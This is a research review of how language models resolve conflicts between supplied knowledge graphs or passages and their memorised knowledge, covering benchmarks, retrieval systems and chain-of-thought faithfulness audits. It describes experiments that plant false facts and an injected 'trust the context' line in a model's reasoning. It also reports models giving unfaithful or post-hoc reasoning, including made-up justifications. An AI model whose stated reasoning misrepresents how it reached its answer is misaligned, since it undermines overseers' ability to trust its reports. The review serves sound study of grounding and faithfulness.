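| Path cut | The same facts without one link of that path | Insufficient information |
| Plausible distractors | The path, plus the French franc as a former currency | Euro |
| Hub distractors | The path, plus heavily linked entities such as Europe and the EU | Euro |
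| Answer swapped | The French franc in place of the euro | French franc |

The model chooses among the real answer, the swapped-in answer, "Insufficient information to answer" and one more wrong answer. These four options stay in the same order for all five graphs.

A model that ignored the graph and always knew the real answer would score 100% with three of the graphs and 0% with the other two, for an average of 60%. Pham and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which averaged 57.2% with the whole graph in the prompt. The average is therefore almost useless for measuring grounding, and only the separate results for each graph are informative.

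With the whole graph in the prompt, the model was right 62.8% of the time when the graph was intact, 62.1% with plausible distractors and 55.4% when the path was cut. The overall average implies a mean of 52.8% for the other two conditions, hubs and swapped answers. If hubs reduced accuracy as little as plausible distractors did, accuracy with swapped answers was only about 43%.

The same model also answered using evidence that four retrieval systems selected from each graph. RAPTOR organises evidence into layers of summaries, the FAICO-style system looks for connected facts, and LightRAG and GraphRAG build indexes of the graph. The first row of this table is a separate baseline that always retrieves.

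| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Path cut | Plausible distractors | Hub distractors | Answer swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 60.9 | 54.6 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| RAPTOR | 62.2 | 52.6 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 40.5 |
| LightRAG | 49.3 | 44.3 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 36.4 |
| FAICO-style | 31.3 | 69.9 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| GraphRAG | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 |

GraphRAG's scores mostly reflect technical failure, since only 30% of its runs produced a readable answer and the rest were counted as wrong. LightRAG ran on 2,946 of the questions. The FAICO-style system did best when the path was cut, but its low scores elsewhere suggest that the system led the model to choose "insufficient information" far too often.

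Every system did worse with swapped answers than with intact graphs, and the always-retrieve baseline lost 18.5 points. Reliance on memory is the most obvious explanation, but we can't calculate a memorisation ratio from these scores, because a wrong choice on a swapped graph may be the remembered answer, the refusal or the fourth option. The model also got nearly four in ten questions wrong when memory and graph agreed, so many of its errors are unrelated to conflict between the two.

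A further experiment shows why a system can't tell from the question alone whether it needs the graph. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions the model could answer unaided, and retrieved evidence only for the others. The more aggressive version retrieved for 32% of questions. Compared with constant retrieval, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average but by 9.7 points on swapped answers, because it did not retrieve evidence for the questions on which the graph had to override a strong memory.

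GRACE doesn't test whether reasoning steps make any of this better or worse, because none of its conditions varies whether the model reasons before choosing an option. Pham and colleagues also don't state whether the model does so.

### Relevant facts are not always enough

Marking the relevant triples might help when a model fails to use them. Pham and colleagues trained a small network to score each fact's relevance to the question, accounting for which facts share an entity, and wrote the scores beside the unchanged graph. A later version adds a gate that can return "insufficient information" before the model answers.

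| Whole graph in the prompt | Intact | Path cut | Plausible distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 62.8% | 55.4% | 62.1% |
| Relevance scores | 69.0% | 47.4% | 66.6% |
| Relevance scores and gate | 69.0% | 67.9% | 60.1% |

The scores helped with every graph that still supported an answer, and most of all with swapped answers, where accuracy rose by 7.6 points. When the path was cut, they lowered accuracy by 8 points. The cut removes the facts that the network learned in training to mark as critical, so the network can only draw attention to other facts. Facts about Paris and France are still relevant to a question about French currency, but they don't answer it without the missing link.

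The gate deals with this by scoring the graph as a whole. If s(q, G) is its estimate that graph G supports an answer to question q, the rule is

answer = "insufficient information" if s(q, G) < τ, and the model's choice otherwise

The network learns s from pairs of intact and cut graphs. Let γ be the raw score before it is converted to a probability. The training penalty for each pair is

log(1 + exp(m − γ(q, intact) + γ(q, cut)))

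which shrinks as the intact graph's score rises above the cut graph's by more than the margin m. A similar penalty compares the right question with a mismatched one, so that the network can't just reward graphs that look complete. Pham and colleagues chose the threshold τ on 300 separate questions.

With the gate, average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 62.8%, a gain of 5.6 points (95% interval 5.0 to 6.2). The gate also rejected some answerable graphs with plausible distractors, where accuracy was 2 points lower than with no guidance.

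The improvement with the path cut may be partly an artefact. About 99% of the cut graphs contain an entity labelled "Unknown", and a network trained on intact and cut pairs could learn to detect that label. The gate might do much worse on graphs where missing facts aren't marked this way. The unaided model recognised only 55% of the cut graphs as insufficient, even though nearly all of them contain the label.

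### A graph about something else

Canedo paired each question with the graph of a different question. Six models answered under one prompt that restricted them to the supplied facts and another that let them add their own knowledge.

| Answer F1 | Supplied facts only | Memory allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's graph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No graph | 0.035 | 0.299 |

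Under this prompt the models mostly declined to answer, so the score of 0.005 doesn't mean that the wrong graph misled them. When the prompt allowed memory, F1 with the wrong graph was 0.551 on questions that the model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest, so nearly all the correct answers came from recall. The model couldn't rely on recall with a company's private graph, because it would have memorised none of it.

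This experiment both removes the evidence and adds irrelevant material. It resembles GRACE's cut-path test more than its swapped-answer test, because the wrong triples rarely contradict the model's memory of anything related to the question. Canedo therefore doesn't treat it as a measure of what an attacker could do by planting false facts.

A test of whether irrelevant triples suppress memory would compare the wrong graph with no graph under the same prompt. Canedo's closest comparison shows a drop of 0.068, but the no-graph prompt was worded differently, asking the model to answer to the best of its knowledge. This difference could account for some or all of the drop.

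A wrong graph also raised some models' scores and lowered others'. GPT-5 rose from 0.334 with no graph to 0.387 with a wrong one, and GPT-5 Mini rose from 0.282 to 0.356, while Claude Haiku fell to 0.027 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost all of its score. The two GPT models are reasoning models, so perhaps thinking helped them to ignore an irrelevant graph. The evidence for this is weak, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also has a thinking stage and the two GPT models share a developer.

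### What the grounding instruction does

The largest effect in Canedo's study is in the bottom row of that table. With no facts in the prompt, the instruction to use only the supplied facts cut F1 from 0.299 to 0.035, because the models followed it even when that left them unable to answer. With a reworded version of the instruction, F1 was 0.019.

This effect explains Canedo's retracted finding (first row below) that the graph hurt at three and four hops. "Strict" means the prompt that allows the model to use only the supplied facts.

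| Change in F1 from adding the graph | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt with the graph, free prompt without | gain | gain | −0.082 | −0.338 |
| Strict prompt in both | +0.809 | +0.521 | +0.268 | +0.147 |
| Memory allowed in both | +0.699 | +0.234 | +0.061 | −0.120 |

At four hops, the score with the graph is about 0.21 in both of the first two rows, but the baseline is 0.545 when the models could use memory and 0.061 when they couldn't. The graph appeared to lower the score because models that weren't allowed to use memory were being compared with models that were.

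Despite the retraction, a poor graph may well hurt a model that would otherwise have recalled the answer. In the last row, where the models could use memory throughout, the score at four hops fell from 0.545 to 0.425 with the graph. That result covers 12 questions, which is too few to establish the effect. Only 4 of them had their answer in the graph, and the two prompts still differed somewhat in wording.

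A practitioner would most like to know how much the instruction lowers performance when the graph is correct. Canedo shows that his scorer can't support the apparent F1 drop of about 0.05 (0.627 versus 0.579). The scoring program looks for the "Answer:" line that the strict prompt requires. The free prompt sets no format, so the program often falls back on a cruder method of reading ordinary prose.

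The instruction appears to lower the score by 0.045 with the fallback on and raise it by 0.039 with the fallback off. Both results are statistically significant and come from the same stored replies. Testing more questions wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the prompt determines the reply format and the format affects the score. Canedo proposes asking for the same format under both prompts, checking that the scorer reads the replies equally well, and varying the restriction separately from the demand for cited evidence.

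### Passages that contradict what a model believes

Most research on conflicts between evidence and memory uses text passages, and its early results looked incompatible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in the entity-swap tests that Longpre and colleagues ran in 2021. In 2023, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

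Jeripity Venkata argues that when one name in a passage is swapped, the false name looks out of place because the rest of the passage still fits the original answer. A passage written around the false answer doesn't have this mismatch. The explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata bases it on the earlier papers without testing it, and the two groups also used different generations of models.

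The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) reports that models tested by Xie and colleagues readily accepted a coherent passage when it was the only evidence. When the models also saw evidence for their existing belief, they were strongly biased towards that belief.

To study conflicts in chains of facts, Qian, Zhao and Wu (2023), in *Merge Conflicts!*, repeatedly questioned GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, MPT-7B, and built a graph of the facts each model gave consistently. They then inserted a false statement and asked about one hop at a time, keeping the conversation in the prompt. In their main example, the statement "The capital of China is London" changes the final answer from China Zun, a Beijing skyscraper, to The Shard in London, through later hops that are sound but start from the wrong city.

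False statements had more effect when they directly contradicted a belief, named something of the right type (another city rather than an animal), or came with several sentences of detail. Even unrelated statements sometimes changed the answers. Beliefs held with low confidence were more likely to change. Step-by-step prompting also proceeds one hop at a time, so a single false triple in the chain can redirect every step after it.

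Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested models on tasks that determine whether the supplied passage or the model's memory is the right source. They first identified each model's answer from memory by asking the question in several wordings and checking that the model rejected the alternative. They then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answers that boulders thrown up by an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

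When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When it had to answer only from the passage, an absurd contradiction lowered its accuracy by about 31 points. The model therefore relied too much on the passage in the first task and too much on memory in the second, which a general preference for one source can't explain.

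All the multiple-choice results in *Task Matters* come from models that wrote an explanation before choosing an option. Since none of them answered directly, the results can't show what the explanation changed, but they do show that writing one doesn't reliably stop a model from using the wrong source.

Sun and colleagues also tried to strengthen the contradicting passages. Adding an explanation of the contradiction made models follow the passage more, which helped when the answer was supposed to come from the passage and hurt when it was supposed to come from memory. Repeating the passage to match the length of the version with the explanation helped at least as much in the first case and did less harm in the second. A chain of thought that copies a supplied triple also repeats the evidence, right before the answer, so copying might similarly strengthen grounding. The experiment didn't test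 this, because the repetition was in the passage, not in the model's output.

The same bias affects grading. On 50 free-text answers, human graders agreed with each other more closely than GPT-4o agreed with them (a kappa of 0.90 against 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache with motor oil. The tested model repeated this advice, matching the answer key, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A study that alters the evidence and uses a model to grade the answers may therefore undercount those that followed the evidence. GRACE avoids this problem by using fixed answer options.

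### Answering before the evidence arrives

A written chain could weaken grounding if the model states its remembered answer early and then sticks to it. Jeripity Venkata tested a strong form of this on 450 PopQA questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one sentence asserting a false answer. In one condition, the prompt contained the question and the false sentence, and in another it also restated the model's earlier answer. In the last, the model's earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation, before the false sentence.

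| Answers that followed the false sentence | Sentence alone | Reminder of earlier answer | Own answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 80% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 70% | 73% |

Four of the five models followed the sentence clearly less often after giving their own answer. DeepSeek's figure overstates how much it relied on memory, because a quarter of its answers in the last condition followed neither source. Only about 21% repeated its earlier answer, which gives a memorisation ratio of 28%.

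The models resisted the false sentence most when the subject was well known. After committing to an answer, Claude followed the false sentence for 95% of the questions on the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 72% of those on the most-visited. Llama's figures were 85% and 54%. Some of the false answers were absurd because a program had drawn them at random from entities of the right type. One named an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Llama had resisted even the bare sentence on 60 questions, in some cases because the false answer was absurd. When Jeripity Venkata removed these questions, the effect of popularity weakened but remained.

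The comparison leaves the effect of commitment uncertain because only the last condition's prompt introduced the false sentence with the words "New source disagrees". Being told of a disagreement may make a model more careful whether or not it has committed to anything.

Independent evidence suggests that a model's own earlier words affect its later answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a yes or no answer in the model's previous turn and then asked a different question. The earlier answer shifted the probability of the next one, although the conversation included no request for consistency.

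The wording of the task had a far larger effect than commitment. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it in 6% of cases, Claude in 8%, Gemini in 12%, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%. Gemini, which commitment had hardly affected, could evidently resist the false sentence but did not do so by default.

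Task difficulty probably explains why the model complied perfectly with "use only the document" in Jeripity Venkata's test, while Sun and colleagues found a 31-point loss under a similar instruction. Jeripity Venkata's sentence states the false answer outright, so the model can copy it, while the passages in *Task Matters* usually required some paraphrase or inference. A multi-hop question over an altered graph is closer to the *Task Matters* case.

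### Reasoning about a false passage

In ordinary step-by-step prompting, the evidence is in the prompt before the model starts to write. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares direct and step-by-step answers in this setting. Its benchmark, Epi-Scale, has 2,250 questions from three public datasets, each with its original passage and a falsified one. The falsified passages swap an entity, shift a date, introduce a contradiction or add distracting evidence. The answer marked correct is always the true one, so a model that faithfully follows a false passage gets the question wrong.

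They also tried a five-stage prompt. The model states the answer the passage implies, states its own answer, compares the two, isolates the claim that causes any conflict and judges whether it violates established history or science, and then decides.

| Accuracy with falsified passages | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 63.0% | 79.0% | 76.0% | 79.4% |
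| Step-by-step prompt | 63.7% | 73.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| Both answers stated, then resolved | 78.1% | 81.2% | 80.6% | 82.0% |

Chain-of-thought prompting made all three Claude models less accurate, by 2.8 to 5.4 points (sampling error is about 2.5 points). The score doesn't distinguish between following the false passages more often and making other mistakes. Gemini's average accuracy barely changed, but it rose by 5 points on contradictions and 4 on swapped entities, and fell by 6 on shifted dates.

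These results go against the idea that free reasoning makes models rely more on memory. If it did, reasoning steps should have raised accuracy here, because memory was the better source. But many of the falsified passages must still have contained evidence for the true answer, because Gemini scored 63.0% with a falsified passage and 44.7% with no passage. A drop in accuracy could therefore also mean that the model made poorer use of good evidence.

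Stating both answers moved the models away from false passages, most clearly in Gemini. Much of that gain came from the instruction to check for conflict. A single sentence telling Gemini to override the passage when it contradicted established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%, more than two thirds of the full procedure's gain. Accuracy was only 40.1% with five empty stages, such as restating the question, so the gain did not come from writing more, though some of the wrong answers may have been formatting errors.

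The procedure lowered Gemini's accuracy on the original, correct passages from 84.9% to 67.2%, which cancelled its benefit over the whole benchmark. *Don't Pick a Winner* reports the same trade-off on supplied graphs. Its own benchmark, also named GRACE, gives each question a right, missing, wrong or mixed graph. Each method the paper tests does well on right graphs or wrong ones, but not both. When memory and the graph disagree, one of them is probably wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

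In the most misleading case, Chen and colleagues took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions people often get wrong, and supplied the most common misconception as the passage. Gemini answered 15.0% correctly with the ordinary prompt and 62.0% after stating both answers. They did not test these questions without a passage, so it is unknown how much the misconceptions lowered accuracy.

Better answers did not always depend on the written analysis. Chen and colleagues inserted the line "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the model's reasoning and had it answer. With the five-stage prompt, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The Claude models' accuracy changed by only a few per cent, even though the prompt had helped them too. The inserted line is both a false statement and an order to trust the passage, so Gemini's drop may be partly due to following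 that order.

### Thinking on and off under conflict

A cleaner test compares the same model with its thinking stage on and off. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thinking in a Crowd* with two small models and 6,828 multiple-choice questions from school science and language lessons. They placed short statements before the question, some helpful and some false. For example, one false statement before a question about figures of speech defines a paradox as an exaggeration.

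| Accuracy, thinking off → on | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 86.4% → 96.2% | 70.1% → 83.1% |
| One helpful statement | 90.3% → 97.1% | 81.6% → 89.3% |
| One false statement | 76.2% → 79.9% | 69.7% → 71.2% |
| Two false statements | 74.9% → 77.0% | 63.6% → 62.5% |
| One helpful and one false | 85.8% → 93.0% | 74.4% → 83.3% |

Two false statements lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11.5 points with thinking off and 19.2 points with it on. Hunyuan's accuracy fell by 6.5 and 20.6 points, respectively. The paper concludes that thinking amplifies the effect of misinformation. Yet in all but one of these comparisons, the model was still more accurate with thinking on.

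The larger loss with thinking on could also come from the questions that the models answered correctly only in that mode. With no statements in the prompt, these made up 10.9% of all questions for Qwen and 20.5% for Hunyuan. Those answers depended on working from premises, so a false premise would be especially likely to make them wrong. Losing most of them would account for the whole difference between the two modes, even if thinking made the models no more likely to accept false statements on the questions they could answer in either mode.

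On either reading, the false statements affected the answer through the reasoning, so the evidence was not ignored. The same behaviour would improve the score in a test like GRACE's swapped graph, where the altered fact counts as correct.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether models trust a source because it looks scientific. With thinking on, a plausible presentation influenced Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and especially Qwen more, and Claude Haiku slightly less. No model got better at noticing impossible statistics in either mode. The researchers conclude that the misplaced trust exists before the reasoning starts, and that reasoning doesn't correct it.

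*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when their sources contradict each other. In one setting, Qwen3-8B fell from 86% to 22%, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 84% to 55%. In another, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points and DeepSeek lost 21, so which model loses more can depend on the kind of conflict. These are different models of very different sizes, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to thinking.

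Switching thinking off may not remove the reasoning either. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that six models with thinking off mostly gave bare answers to yes-or-no questions, but often wrote out inferences before answering open-ended ones. Such reasoning should be less of a problem in multiple-choice tests such as GRACE or *Thinking in a Crowd* than in tests with free answers.

Long reasoning can also make a model use the prompt less accurately, even when the prompt doesn't conflict with the model's memory. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models solved a mathematics problem and then had to look up the result in a dictionary supplied in the prompt. When a model had solved the problem correctly, the researchers stopped it at the look-up and supplied the correct key and the start of the entry, so that it only had to copy the rest. The models still frequently copied the wrong value. A reasoning model whose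 answer differs from an altered graph may therefore have misread the graph instead of recalling something else, and only a count of answers that match neither the graph nor the model's memory can distinguish the two.

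## Checking the written steps against the graph and the answer

Altering the graph can show what an answer depends on, but someone who receives a single answer with written steps usually can't rerun the question on altered graphs and can only check the steps. A knowledge graph makes this easier than it is for most writing, because each factual step should correspond to a triple that a program can look up. This check measures path validity but not step faithfulness, since a model can write a valid path through the graph and still get its answer some other way.

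### Turning sentences into a path

Nguyen and colleagues introduced the audit in 2024. They showed each model five worked examples with numbered steps and then asked a multi-hop question. The prompt contained no graph, so the models wrote their steps from memory.

A program then matched each step to a triple. It used Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns sentences into vectors, to find the ten triples closest in meaning to the step. It rescored those ten with the formula

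score = (c + h + t) / 3

where c is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, and h and t measure, from 0 to 1, how fully the names of the triple's subject and object appear in the step. The program kept the triple with the highest score and joined the triples for all the steps into a path.

The path had to pass three tests. Each step needed a best score of at least 0.7, or it counted as a factual error. Each triple after the first had to start from the entity where the previous one ended, or the path was incoherent. Finally, the path had to end in the correct answer.

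In the Orvane question, the step "The founder of Orvane Instruments is Mirel Tasko" might have a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the right triple (the similarities here are invented). Both names appear in full, so the score is (0.85 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.95 and the step passes. If the model falsely writes that the founder is Jana Wirth, the step could match a triple in the graph that names her as chief executive of the same company. With a similarity of 0.70, the false step would score 0.90 and also pass. When a step names both entities, a similarity of 0.1 is enough to reach the threshold. The factual test therefore mainly checks which entities the step names, and hardly checks the relation between them.

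Two of the paper's examples show that the program can accept a step that the matched triple doesn't support and reject a correct one. The program matched "Rihanna was raised in Barbados" to a triple about her nationality, and the paper lists this chain as correct reasoning. Another model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The graph gives the place as Easton, a town in Connecticut, but the match scored only 0.57 and the paper lists the reasoning as incorrect.

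### Right answers without valid paths

Before auditing the models' own chains, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise a valid path. They gave each model a question, its answer and a path, and asked for a yes or no. They made invalid paths by replacing entities at random, shuffling the triples or taking a path from a different question. Without worked examples, the models scored between 75% and 93%, and the researchers concluded that the models know enough to reason faithfully.

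Each of these scores is an average over four kinds of path, three of them invalid, so a model that rejected every path would score 75%. Llama 2 70B scored 78% but accepted only 19% of the valid paths, while ChatGPT scored 90% and accepted 70%. Asking for reasoning before the verdict barely changed the scores without examples, and with examples it lowered the scores of five of the six models by 6 to 18 points.

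The main audit covered 1,421 questions from Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) and 1,813 from GrailQA, all needing at least two hops. The answer and path scores below are F1 scores that also penalise refusals and replies in the wrong format. The share columns, calculated from the other columns, give the percentage of right answers that came with a valid path.

| Model | CWQ answer | CWQ path | Share | GrailQA answer | GrailQA path | Share |
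|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 69% | 16.4 | 2.1 | 13% |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 19.4 | 60% | 13.4 | 1.6 | 12% |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 27.4 | 68% | 18.8 | 2.1 | 11% |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 36% | 18.3 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 68% | 22.1 | 2.9 | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 74% | 23.7 | 4.2 | 18% |

The average gap between answers and paths was about 16 points on both datasets. Nguyen and colleagues report that the gap widens as models get larger, and suggest that large models may be able to answer without needing to reason. The gap doesn't follow this pattern on CWQ, where it is 11 points for Mistral 7B, 29 for the mid-sized Vicuna and 13 for ChatGPT, which the paper treats as the largest model. On GrailQA the gap does grow with size, but almost no path counts as valid there, so the gap nearly equals the answer score and rises with it. The share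 of right answers with a valid path doesn't fall with size on either dataset, and it is highest for ChatGPT.

Better prompts raised both the answer and path scores but didn't close the gap between them. Adding the sequence of relations to each worked example raised ChatGPT's answer score on CWQ by 1.9 points and its path score by 1.5. Sampling four chains and reporting the best result raised its path score by 3.6 points and narrowed the gap from 12.7 points to 11.0.

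One of the paper's examples of a right answer with an invalid path comes from a question about the currency of the country that also uses the Brazilian cruzado. The correct path has two links:

```
(Brazilian cruzado, currency formerly used, Brazil)
(Brazil, currency used, Brazilian real)
```

The model wrote in its first step that the cruzado was the currency of Brazil from 1986 to 1989, and in its second that Brazil is the country where the cruzado was used. It then answered "Brazilian real", which is correct. Both steps are true, but they match the same triple, so the path goes from the cruzado to Brazil twice and never reaches the real.

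This chain fails the test of path validity, but we can infer little about step faithfulness from that. The model may have written "Brazil" and then used that name to recall the current currency, without writing down the last link. In that case the steps are an accurate but incomplete account of how it got the answer. It may also have associated the cruzado with the real from the start and written the same text, without using the steps to get the answer.

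### Valid paths that the audit rejects

The size of the gap also depends on the graph used for checking. To keep that graph small, Nguyen and colleagues combined the graphs returned by the benchmark questions' own database queries instead of searching all of Freebase. A model that reached the right answer through true facts outside those graphs would be marked as making a factual error. This may partly explain why so few GrailQA paths passed.

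Two PhD students checked the program's verdicts on 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ responses. They judged 95% of the chains the program accepted to be valid, but the program accepted only 84% of the chains they considered valid. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, ChatGPT's true path score is about 37.1 × 0.954 / 0.839 = 42.2, and the gap shrinks from 12.7 points to about 8.

Even that correction may be too small. The students worked from the same reference paths as the program and had instructions to mark a step wrong if its entities or relation weren't in those paths, so they would have rejected most alternative routes too. Nobody ran this check on GrailQA, where the gap is largest.

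Because the models answered from memory, the audit can't measure grounding. When the graph is in the prompt, a program can at least check whether the triples a model cites appear in the graph. In Canedo's standard condition, 91% did. But a model can copy a triple correctly without using it.

### A model as the judge of grounding

A quicker approach is to ask another model whether the answer came from the supplied triples. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, did this for RAPL, a system that finds paths in Freebase and puts them in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer relied on the retrieved information, giving 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average was at least 0.9 on both WebQSP and CWQ, whether GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The paper calls this average a "hallucination score",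 although a high score means the judge found few hallucinations.

The judge reads only the triples and the reply, not the computation that produced the reply. It therefore can't distinguish a grounded answer, which the model derived from the triples, from a post-rationalised one, which the model recalled and the triples happen to support.

In the paper's other results, GPT-4o-mini gave at least one correct answer to 63.8% of the WebQSP questions without a graph and to 92.2% with RAPL's paths. If adding the graph doesn't help the model remember more answers, memory could account for at most 69% (63.8 / 92.2) of the successes with RAPL's paths, and the graph must account for at least 31%. A judge's score of 0.9 doesn't narrow this range, because when memory and the graph support the same answer, the judge would probably give the same verdict whichever one the model used.

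Yao and colleagues also scored only the questions where the model gave at least one correct answer. This excludes any cases where a model ignored the right triple and answered wrongly from memory, which would be the clearest failures of grounding.

### When the answer changes and the argument stays the same

A better way to test whether a model's steps are faithful is to make the model change its answer and see whether its reasoning changes too. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used 200 PopQA questions, half about the most-viewed subjects and half about the least-viewed, and paired each with a source that asserted a false answer. The eight model set-ups included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking both on and off. Each reply contained reasoning, then a confidence rating from 1 to 5, then an answer.

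The comparison covers the obscure questions under two prompts. One showed the model its own earlier answer before the false source, and the other told it to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other. The two chains in these cases still had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for chains about unrelated questions.

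For example, a false source said that Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Under both prompts, Claude wrote that he was a Japanese amateur astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. Under one prompt, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and partly accepted the source. Under the other, it wrote that the claim didn't fit what it knew, and rejected it.

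Most of the text therefore stated what the model knew about the subject, which had no reason to change. The reasoning may still have explained the decision. Before comparing the chains, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", where a model would state which source it was following. The possibility of a second Tsutomu Seki is also a reason for accepting the source, though one sentence has little effect on the similarity of two paragraphs. The experiment shows that readers can't tell from the facts in a chain which source the model will follow, but it can't show whether a sentence that gives a reason is true.

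GPT-4o was the one model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. In the pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, its steps cited specific facts when its earlier answer was in the conversation, but stated that it had no specific knowledge when it was told to rely on itself. GPT-4o had 12 pairs and the other models had 3 to 13 each, so the comparison between models is weak. For models with a thinking stage, the private reasoning changed slightly more than the visible steps did, mainly because of Gemini.

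Confidence ratings were more informative about the decision. On obscure questions, the average rating was 2.98 when a model accepted the false answer, 4.42 when the model rejected it, and 3.70 when the model gave neither answer. Models also rated their confidence slightly higher on facts they had answered correctly before seeing the source. The correlation was only 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation. Within this group, the subject's popularity explained none of it.

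However, a reader couldn't rely on the ratings alone. Claude rated its confidence 4 in both of the Tsutomu Seki replies, and Gemini gave a 5 in 91% of its responses. Across all prompts and subjects, Claude's ratings barely correlated with its decisions, although the correlation was strong (−0.59) on obscure questions under the two prompts compared here. The rating also came after the reasoning, so it may partly reflect how convincing the written argument sounded.

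### The same question in reverse

The false source puts pressure on the model, so some of the mismatch could be specific to conflicts. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompt. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which one question reverses the other, so exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

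Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

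Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model's answers also had to be biased towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and the question with lower accuracy had to be the one whose correct answer went against that bias. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. A longer budget raised Claude's rate slightly. It often left questions unanswered with the short budget, but sometimes gave made-up reasons for a yes or no with the longer one.

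Another explanation is that the wording affects which facts a model recalls. It might recall one release date for a film when asked whether the film came out before another, and a different date when the question is reversed. Each chain would then accurately report the facts that led to its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that, in the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs had inconsistent facts and no change of argument, so this explanation could account for those pairs. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but switched its argument, which a difference in recall can't explain.

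A graph with release dates would expose the invented date, but checking the Gemini chains against a graph would find no factual errors, because the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina. The problem shows only when the two replies are compared. Arcuschin and colleagues stress that most responses remain faithful, and recommend using written steps more to discard unreliable answers than to certify good ones.

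### Deleting one step at a time

Some researchers test whether reasoning steps are faithful by editing the chain. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time, gave the model the question with the remaining sentences, and recorded whether its answer changed. They also tried each sentence alone to see whether it was enough to get the same answer.

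| Medical exam questions | Removals that changed the answer | Single sentences that gave the same answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 22.1% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 73.2% | 24.1% | 26.2% |

The rate was 24% for o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4 with reasoning on. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when removing steps rarely matters and the chain doesn't improve accuracy.

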